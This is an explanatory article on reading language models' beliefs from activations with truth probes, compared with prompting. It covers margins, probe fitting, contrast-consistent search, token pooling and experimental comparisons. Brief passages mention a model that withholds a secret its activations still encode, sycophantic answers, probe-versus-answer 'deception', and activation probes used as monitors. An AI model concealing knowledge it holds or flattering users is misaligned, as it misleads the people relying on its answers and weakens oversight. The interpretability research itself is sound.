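# Reading a language model's beliefs from its activations, compared with asking the model

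## What is the difference between asking a model and probing it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Models learn many facts, and plenty of errors, from the enormous amounts of writing they are trained on. One way to find out whether a model has a particular fact right is to ask it. Another is to read the numbers it computes between receiving the question and producing the answer. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small, separately trained classifier that takes in those numbers and outputs a label such as "true" or "false".

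Asking a model and probing it can give different answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns high probability to "yes" when asked "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting sang in a band called The Police.) A probe on the same model's internals picks "no". To interpret such a disagreement, it helps to know what each method measures.

### From text to numbers and back

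Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out step by step. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the numbers sitting at "capital" come to reflect that "Sydney" came before. A feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back on:

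state after the layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds

This running total is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions, which is a good reason to probe it. The numbers at one layer and one position are called an activation, or hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position.

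After the final layer, the next token depends directly on the numbers at the last position, the only one with access to the whole text. The model multiplies those numbers by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

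### Four ways of asking

"Just ask it" covers at least four procedures, and they don't measure the same thing.

The most natural way to ask a model a question is to let it write freely and read the reply. Somebody then has to interpret the reply, and some replies contain no answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 1,200 logic questions and told it to answer with exactly one word, YES or NO. Neither word appeared in 113 of the replies.

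A forced choice avoids this by comparing only two tokens. The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the answer is yes if the margin is above zero and no if it is below. However, the forced answer may not be the one the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the written answers of instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow instructions.

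The third procedure is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its own answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to the option "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and its value was not very informative. It was considerably better with examples.

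Finally, you can ask the model to state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". This differs from P(True), which is a probability the researcher reads off the model's output scores, because a stated probability is just more text the model generates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these stated figures cluster near the top of the scale however well the model performs.

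Whether token probability or stated probability better measures a model's confidence can depend on the wording around the question. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the probability of its tokens. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by token probability also changed, enough that token probability went from clearly worse than stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones to somewhat better. Anyone who reports that a model's answer disagrees with a probe therefore has to specify which answer they mean and which prompt it followed.

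### What a probe is

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard definition: a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's representations. For truth, the property is whether a statement is true. Most truth probes are linear. Such a probe has one weight for each number in the activation, multiplies, adds everything up, and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

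A score above zero counts as "true". To find the weights, researchers usually need statements already labeled true or false, though some methods work without labels. They also need the activations, so in practice they have to run the model on their own machines or work for the company that owns it.

Asking a forced-choice question is similar to probing, because both apply a linear readout to an activation. The margin is a weighted sum of the activation at the last position after the final layer, and its weights are the unembedding weights for "yes" minus those for "no". The model's training fixes those weights, whereas you fit a probe's weights yourself and can apply the probe at any layer.

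### Three levels of access

It is useful to sort all of these methods by what they require a researcher to see.

| Level | What the researcher sees | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Text only | Free text, stated probability |
| Output probabilities | Scores for possible next tokens | Margin, P(True) |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model | Probes |

Auditors use similar terms. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call the first black-box access. They call full access to the system white-box and anything in between grey-box, which can include access to some activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses "grey-box" more narrowly, for access to the next-token probabilities but not the internals, which is the middle row of the table.

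For commercial models, the middle row depends on access that the provider can withdraw. In July 2025 Google began offering log probabilities for its Gemini models, with up to 20 alternatives per token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.02 means about 98%. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer versions had stopped returning them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Developers can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is slow and gives only rough figures.

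### One statement at all three levels

Suppose a researcher gives a model the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra) and asks whether it is true, yes or no. The numbers below are invented, and the activation has three numbers instead of the thousands in a real one.

Say the final activation is (2, −1, 1). The unembedding weights for "yes" are (1.0, 0.5, 1.2), so its logit is 2.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. The weights for "no" are (0.6, −0.3, 0.4), so its logit is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9. The margin is 0.8, so if "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, "yes" gets a probability of 69%, and the model writes "Yes".

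A probe with weights (−0.5, 0.9, 0.3) and constant 0.2 gives the same activation a score of −1.0 − 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = −1.4. Because the score is below zero, the probe classifies the statement as false.

Someone who sees only the text learns that the model answered "Yes". The output probabilities would also show that "Yes" was only weakly favored. Someone with access to the activation could weight its numbers differently than the model does and get the opposite answer.

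Information can only be lost on the way from activation to margin to answer. You can't tell from the word "Yes" whether the margin was 0.8 or 8, and you can't recover the activation from a margin of 0.8, because many activations produce that margin. One of them is (0, 0, 1), where the probe's score is +0.5, or "true". Villuri and colleagues state the general point as a formal result for forced choices: the answer is a function of the margin and the margin is a function of the final activation, so the best possible prediction of the truth cannot improve at either step. Picking the word at random according to the probabilities doesn't help, because it only adds noise.

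Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the loss of information in models that take images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of coloured objects and asked whether a certain object was present, requesting a one-word reply, which carries a single bit. Then they trained linear probes to recover the object's colour from eight possibilities, where guessing would be right about 12% of the time. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was 85% accurate when trained on the best layer, but only 14% accurate when trained on the "yes" and "no" logits. Probes given the top thirty or forty logits recovered most of the information, so how much can be read from the output probabilities depends on how many of them are used.

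The result about lost information applies only to the best possible method of reading the activations. An actual probe fitted on a few hundred examples may well do worse than the margin. The result also covers only a single computation. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, each new token sets off another run through the layers, and the final answer can contain conclusions that were not in any activation when the question ended.

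A model's activations are computed from the prompt, so strictly speaking they contain no information that the prompt doesn't. The layers put that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. In a small model that Villuri and colleagues tested, probes on the first few layers could barely tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but by layer 16 they could do so almost perfectly for the same prompts.

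### Keeping score

To compare methods you need more than one statement. Here are six, again with invented numbers:

| Statement | Truth | Margin | Forced answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | 3.1 | yes | 2.6 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | true | 2.2 | yes | 1.9 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | 0.7 | yes | 0.4 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | 0.8 | yes | −1.4 |
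| Toronto is the capital of Canada | false | 0.5 | yes | −0.9 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | 0.3 | yes | −2.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements a method gets right and the share of false statements it gets right. The forced answers are right on all 3 true statements and none of the 3 false ones, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin would get on average, while the probe's is 100%.

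AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. There are nine such pairs here. The margin orders eight of them correctly, all except Canberra and Sydney, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The probe's AUC is 1.

So the margins contain much information that the written answers leave out. They all lie on the "yes" side of zero, and this shift of the whole group is the threshold offset. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 0.6 makes five of the six answers correct.

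Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered YES every time. Yet the margin between its YES and NO scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on its activations reached 0.964.

When a calibrated method gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. The six margins, converted to probabilities, average about 74%, but only half the statements are true, so the model is overconfident. Six items are too few to judge calibration, but the arithmetic is the same for six thousand. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that raising every confidence score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. A method can therefore rank statements very well and still produce poorly calibrated probabilities.

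### Why it matters, and what "belief" means

Most people see only the written answer. If the model above answers that Toronto is the capital of Canada, they can't see that it gave the true statement about Ottawa a much higher score.

A model's answers can mislead for less innocent reasons than carelessness with thresholds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also describe sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user, so its answer partly reflects what the user thinks. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that keep a secret, and reports that one of them refuses to reveal a person's gender even though its activations carry strong signals for "female".

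When a probe and the model's answer disagree, the probe isn't always right. A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues add that even a high-confidence disagreement between probe and answer isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

As a working definition, a belief is whatever internal state makes a model treat a claim as true across tasks. A model that believed Canberra was Australia's capital would name it in a quiz, correct "Sydney" in a student's essay, and plan an embassy visit to Canberra. It is an open question whether models have such states.

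A model can also represent what somebody else believes, which is different from believing it. Suppose a story says that Tom believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and sets off to see the parliament. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of Tom's mistake and send him to Sydney. Its activations presumably encode that Sydney is the capital according to Tom. A probe that detects this information has found Tom's belief rather than the model's.

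## How is a truth probe built?

The probe that classified "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false had made-up weights. To get real weights, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run the model on each, and save its activations. They then fit a classifier to the activations from one layer and one position in the text, and test it on statements about a different subject.

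### Labeled statements and held-out topics

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) followed this procedure with OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, both now long out of date. They expected a model's activations to reflect whether a statement is true because this helps to predict the text that follows. For example, a writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people once believed this, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about other planets.

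"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" uses a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, each true statement comes from a row in a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". A false statement takes a value from another row: "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The true and false statements therefore have almost the same wording.

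For each statement, Azaria and Mitchell saved the 4,096 activation values at the final word from each of five layers. Their classifier was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it was not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for every topic. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. On Llama-2-7b, accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the language model's training data contained more information about cities than about elements.

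They also prompted OPT-6.7b with a few labeled examples and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". This method was right about 54% of the time, which is an easy baseline to beat because OPT-6.7b was not trained to follow instructions.

A flexible classifier can memorize its training set. To test for this, retraining with randomly shuffled labels measured how well the classifier could fit labels unrelated to the statements. Its accuracy on the training statements fell from 86% to 62.5%, so it could memorize a little, but most of its fit to the real labels came from regularities in the activations.

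Testing a probe on a different topic matters because the wording of statements can give away whether they are true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the words and letters of statements, without a language model. For statements of the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", such a classifier reached 99% on new examples of the same form, presumably because a sentence starting with "ninety-eight", for example, is usually true. A probe's 99% score on those statements would therefore be no evidence that the model computes whether they are true. For statements placing a city in a country, wording alone gave 46%, about chance.

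Azaria and Mitchell's probe was less accurate on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b. The layer-28 version was 64% accurate, although its AUC was 0.76. Their probes classified roughly 70% of these statements as true, when only 49% were. After Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. So a misplaced threshold is a problem for probes as well as for the model's answers.

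### Which layer and which word?

A model with 32 layers computes more than 300 activations for a ten-word statement, and a simple probe uses one of them. The early layers have not yet combined the words into a claim, and the last ones mostly serve to choose the next token. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results at layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, both of which have 32 layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

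Most researchers use the activations at the last token, as in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), because only those activations can depend on the whole text.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a technique called patching to find which activations to probe. They gave Llama-2 models two worked examples labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied a single activation from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, let the model finish its computation, and measured how far its answer moved toward TRUE.

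Copying activations made a difference in three places: the name of the city, the last word of the statement together with the period after it, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The second place comes after the city's name and before the question, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations there hold a summary of the statement, possibly including whether it is true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the activation over the period at layer 15.

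Reading activations at the period worked better than reading them at the word before it, where the biggest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. The period doesn't always work, though, since the 70-billion-parameter model had a summary there for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

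If you try every layer and report the best one, some of its advantage over the others will be luck. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) corrects for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels to estimate how well the best layer would do by chance.

### Fitting the weights

The standard way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. It turns the probe's score into a probability that the statement is true:

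p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … The loss for one statement is −log p if it is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false, so a confident mistake gives a large loss. Training adjusts w and b to make the average loss as small as possible.

The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, needs no such search. You average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

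w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The natural cut-off is halfway between the two averages.

The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the model encodes truth by adding 2 to the first. Some other feature, say how famous the city is, moves both numbers up or down together. Six invented statements might look like this:

| Truth | Activation | Difference-of-means score (2h₁) | Logistic regression score (h₁ − h₂) |
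|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| true | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| false | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This vector matches exactly how the model encodes truth. As a classifier, it still gets two of the six statements wrong, because fame also changes the first number.

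Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out fame, and classifies all six examples correctly. With those weights the average loss is 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the weights (2, 0). Doubling (1, −1) to (2, −2) lowers the loss to 0.13. When the data separate perfectly, scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to stop them from growing without limit.

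So the direction that best separates the statements differs from the direction along which the model encodes truth. Adding (2, 0) turns the false statement at (1, 2) into its true counterpart at (3, 2). Moving it along (1, −1) takes it to a point that matches no statement in the table.

Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected version of their probe, with the score wᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. In the example, it would tilt the weights toward (1, −1). If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, logistic regression would find the same direction given unlimited data.

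Each method makes a different assumption. The difference of means is a truth direction only if everything else averages out between the two groups. If the true statements were also longer, the direction would partly reflect length. Logistic regression assumes that a weighted sum can separate the groups, and it will use any feature that helps, including one that happens to correlate with truth in the training set. A small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's can work even if truth doesn't lie along a line, but the added flexibility may not help. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, such networks did worse than logistic regression.

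### From one subject to another

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether Llama-2 models had one representation of truth or a separate one for each kind of statement. They wrote sets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or how two numbers compare, using a fixed template for each set. They added negated versions and statements joined with "and" or "or". When they plotted the activations for one set along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models.

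They then trained probes on one set and tested them on others. Garg later put four of these results, all from difference-of-means probes, next to the accuracy of a classifier trained on wording alone:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish translations, negated | 50% | 96% | 99% |
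| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The top row shows the most impressive result. Comparisons of two numbers share almost no vocabulary with claims about what a Spanish word means, yet a probe trained on one is nearly always right about the other.

The bottom rows show why the training set needs both statements and their opposites. Closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China", tend to appear together in true plain statements ("The city of Beijing is in China") and in false negated ones ("The city of Beijing is not in China"). A probe trained only on plain statements can learn to detect this association instead of truth, and then label negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds prevents this because the association no longer predicts which statements are true.

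The probes might also be detecting likely text, since true sentences are often likely ones. Negated statements help distinguish truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though that ending makes the sentence false. For the negated Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of ordinary, nonfactual text. These did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets, so the truth probes must detect something besides likelihood.

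Finally, they tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They added the probe's direction to the activations for false Spanish statements, scaled to move the average false statement's activations to the average true statement's. An effect of 0 means the answer didn't change, and 1 means the model labeled the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from the cities data had an effect of 0.77, while the logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13. This fits the two-number example, although in the 70B model the effects were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

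But the direction for *likely text* scored 0.70 in the 13B model. This may be because true Spanish statements are nearly always more likely as text than false ones. Either way, a direction can change a model's answers about truth without being a truth direction.

To study why language models represent truth along a line, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained it on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorized individual facts. Over a longer period, true and false statements became linearly separable in its activations, and its predictions of later text improved. Azaria and Mitchell had guessed at roughly this mechanism, though the setting here is much simpler.

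The basic method hasn't changed much since. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They compared fitting methods, layers and token positions by how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on the others. Logistic regression on layer 33 activations, averaged over all the tokens, worked best. A probe trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four, but not on lies told to please a user.

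### Probing without labels

All of these probes need labels from people. If those people share a misconception, the fit will favor a direction that agrees with it. People also can't label claims they can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

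Researchers can write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Exactly one version of this contrast pair is correct, but they don't have to know which. They run the model on both and save the activation at the last token of each.

Every x⁺ ends in "Yes", so a probe could detect that word, give every x⁺ a probability of 1 and every x⁻ a probability of 0, and be perfectly consistent without detecting whether the answers are true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the activations by subtracting the average x⁺ activation from each x⁺ activation and the average x⁻ activation from each x⁻ activation. Suppose one of the numbers in the activations is 5.5 and 4.5 for the "Yes" versions of two questions, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the "No" versions. Subtracting the averages, 5 and 0, leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for "Yes", and −0.5 and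 0.5 for "No". This removes the large gap caused by the word and keeps the small difference within each pair.

The probe itself is linear, with the same formula for p as in logistic regression. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term measures confidence, and is small when at least one probability is near zero. Here is the loss for three pairs of values:

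| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe that output 0.5 for every statement would have a loss of zero without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The confidence term penalizes this solution. The consistency term is still needed, because with the confidence term alone, a probe that output 0 for every statement would also have a loss of zero.

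To answer a question, you average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and say "yes" if the result is above 0.5. However, swapping the two probabilities, for example from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, doesn't change the loss, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation used a small amount of label information. They point out that you could avoid using labels by joining two statements from opposite groups with "and", since the combined statement has to be false.

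They tested the method on six models of the time and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and commonsense questions, with about nine wordings for each dataset. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains no worked examples. The averages below leave out the model T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Spread across wordings (standard deviation) |
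|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Zero-shot, cut-off moved to balance the answers | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than balanced prompting, and its accuracy depended about half as much on the prompt's wording. But moving the cut-off to balance the answers had already improved prompting by 4.4 points without using the model's activations. The advantage of CCS also varied widely between models. On T5, accuracy rose from 58.8% with balanced prompting to 71.5% with CCS, while on RoBERTa it fell from 64.3% to 62.1%.

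Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd questions and answers, including one stating that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of balanced prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to go along with the nonsense in its output while its activations still carry the right answer.

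That reading calls for caution for three reasons. The prefix barely affected most of the other models. A prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the prompt may have hurt accuracy because it was strange, not because it was false. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA was probed, since the model has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that produces the output. CCS stayed accurate on the input layers, but on the output layers its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to the one for prompting.

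A test on the model DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS doesn't just recover the output. Burns and colleagues arranged Amazon reviews so that the model's output scores were not very informative. Those scores gave 71.6% accuracy, and CCS gave 93.7%.

CCS assumes that the model can judge the question and does so while processing the text. It also assumes that the search will find truth, but any other feature that flips between the two versions of a pair achieves an equally low loss. Later objections to the method build on this problem.

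The elaborate loss may not be necessary. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the single direction along which these differences vary most. This direction was 70.1% accurate. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a similar method on pairs of true and false statements. In that paper, the more facts a model could not produce, the further the single direction fell behind a full linear probe.

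### When one token is not enough

Most of the probes so far take one activation per statement. That is reasonable for "Canberra is the capital of Australia," but riskier for a long answer with one false claim in the middle, because the activation at the end may retain little information about that claim. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that each activation holds compressed, filtered information from earlier tokens, and that pooling activations across the text can recover signal that no single position keeps.

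Pooling means combining the activations, or the scores, from many tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer contains a false claim, and a probe flags any score above zero. The probe gives one token a score of 8 and each of the other 99 a score of −0.5. Using only the last token gives −0.5 and misses the claim. Averaging gives about −0.4 and misses it too. Taking the maximum gives 8 and catches the claim, but this method can also raise a false alarm when a single token scores unusually high in an answer with no false claims.

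An attention probe fits the weighting of the tokens along with everything else. It has two lists of weights, q and v. The list q determines how much each token counts, and v supplies the score:

aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ) + b

If q·h is 6 at the suspicious token and 0 everywhere else, that token gets 80% of the weight, since e⁶ is about 403 and the other 99 tokens contribute 1 each. If b is zero, the final score is 6.3, and the probe flags the answer.

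If the answer is instead 10,000 tokens long, the same token gets only 4% of the weight, the score falls to −0.2, and the probe misses the claim. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that attention probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks also raised too many false alarms on long inputs. One of the paper's alternatives keeps several lists like v and takes the highest-scoring token for each, so that harmless text can't dilute the signal.

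Each way of pooling assumes something about where the evidence is. Using the last token works if the model has summarized the text there, averaging works if the evidence is spread throughout, and taking the maximum works if one token carries enough evidence. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token, but it needs enough labeled examples to do so.

The best way to choose or combine tokens varied between experiments. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared six designs, and according to EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*, last-token probes did worse than every design that combined tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got its best results from the last token for environmental content, but from the maximum across tokens for social and governance content. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box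 Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes trained on unbalanced data were consistently worse than simple averaging. When examples of the rarer class are scarce, an attention probe has little data for learning which tokens matter.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, which makes it possible to color each word of the text by its score.

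A direction fitted at the last token can't safely be applied to every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried this, taking the highest score over all tokens, and accuracy fell. Activations in the middle of a sentence differ in mean and spread from those at the end, so a probe that will be applied to every token needs training data from every token.

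## Do probes find knowledge that prompting misses?

In experiments so far, probes have usually been more accurate than the model's own answers. One possible explanation is that the model has the right answer but doesn't give it. Several groups have tested this by prompting and probing the same models on the same questions.

### An early comparison

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared a probe with querying on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models with no training in following instructions. They used yes-or-no questions typed into a search engine (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). Their query method picked whichever of two answers the model assigned the higher probability. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation, trained on labeled question-answer pairs from the same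 dataset.

| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to more than 20. On CREAK, GPT-J's answers were about as accurate as coin flips, while the probe was right 71% of the time.

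Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. They call it confabulation when the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, each method does better on a different part of the data. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. They put that term in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend anything.

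Only the last class fits a model that has the answer but doesn't give it. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the probe was right and the query wrong. CREAK had a significant number of cases in this class, but the probe also made many errors there.

Much of the probes' lead came from better calibration on questions where neither method did much better than guessing. Suppose a model answers "true" to 100 claims with 95% confidence in each, and 50 of them are true. A probe that gets 55 right, with about 55% confidence in each answer, is 5 points more accurate and far better calibrated, but it has found very little knowledge. The real probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas GPT-J's answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

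The last column of the table shows that the answers also contained information the probes lacked. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe in four of six cases. Adding the model's output couldn't have helped if the probe had already captured everything in it.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and queried it again. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The original queries used a single prompt template per experiment, and the researchers thought better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

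### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

One answer is a poor measure of what a model knows. It depends on how the question is worded and how the program picks tokens, and a model that produces "NYC" may still treat "New York City" as wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking instead. You collect many plausible answers to a question, score each with some method, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Then

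K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K works like AUC, except that it compares only pairs of answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise its K by learning which questions are hard. Like AUC, K isn't affected by a threshold offset.

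Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some scoring method that uses its internals gets a higher average K than *every* method that uses only its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

The researchers tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. These are hard to guess and have a single answer. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding), then sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. A separate language model judged which answers were correct, and hand checks found that it was more than 99% accurate.

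They used three external scores. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second corrects this probability for length, because longer answers multiply more factors and so tend to score lower. The third is P(True). They also tried asking the model to state its confidence in words, but dropped this because it worked poorly.

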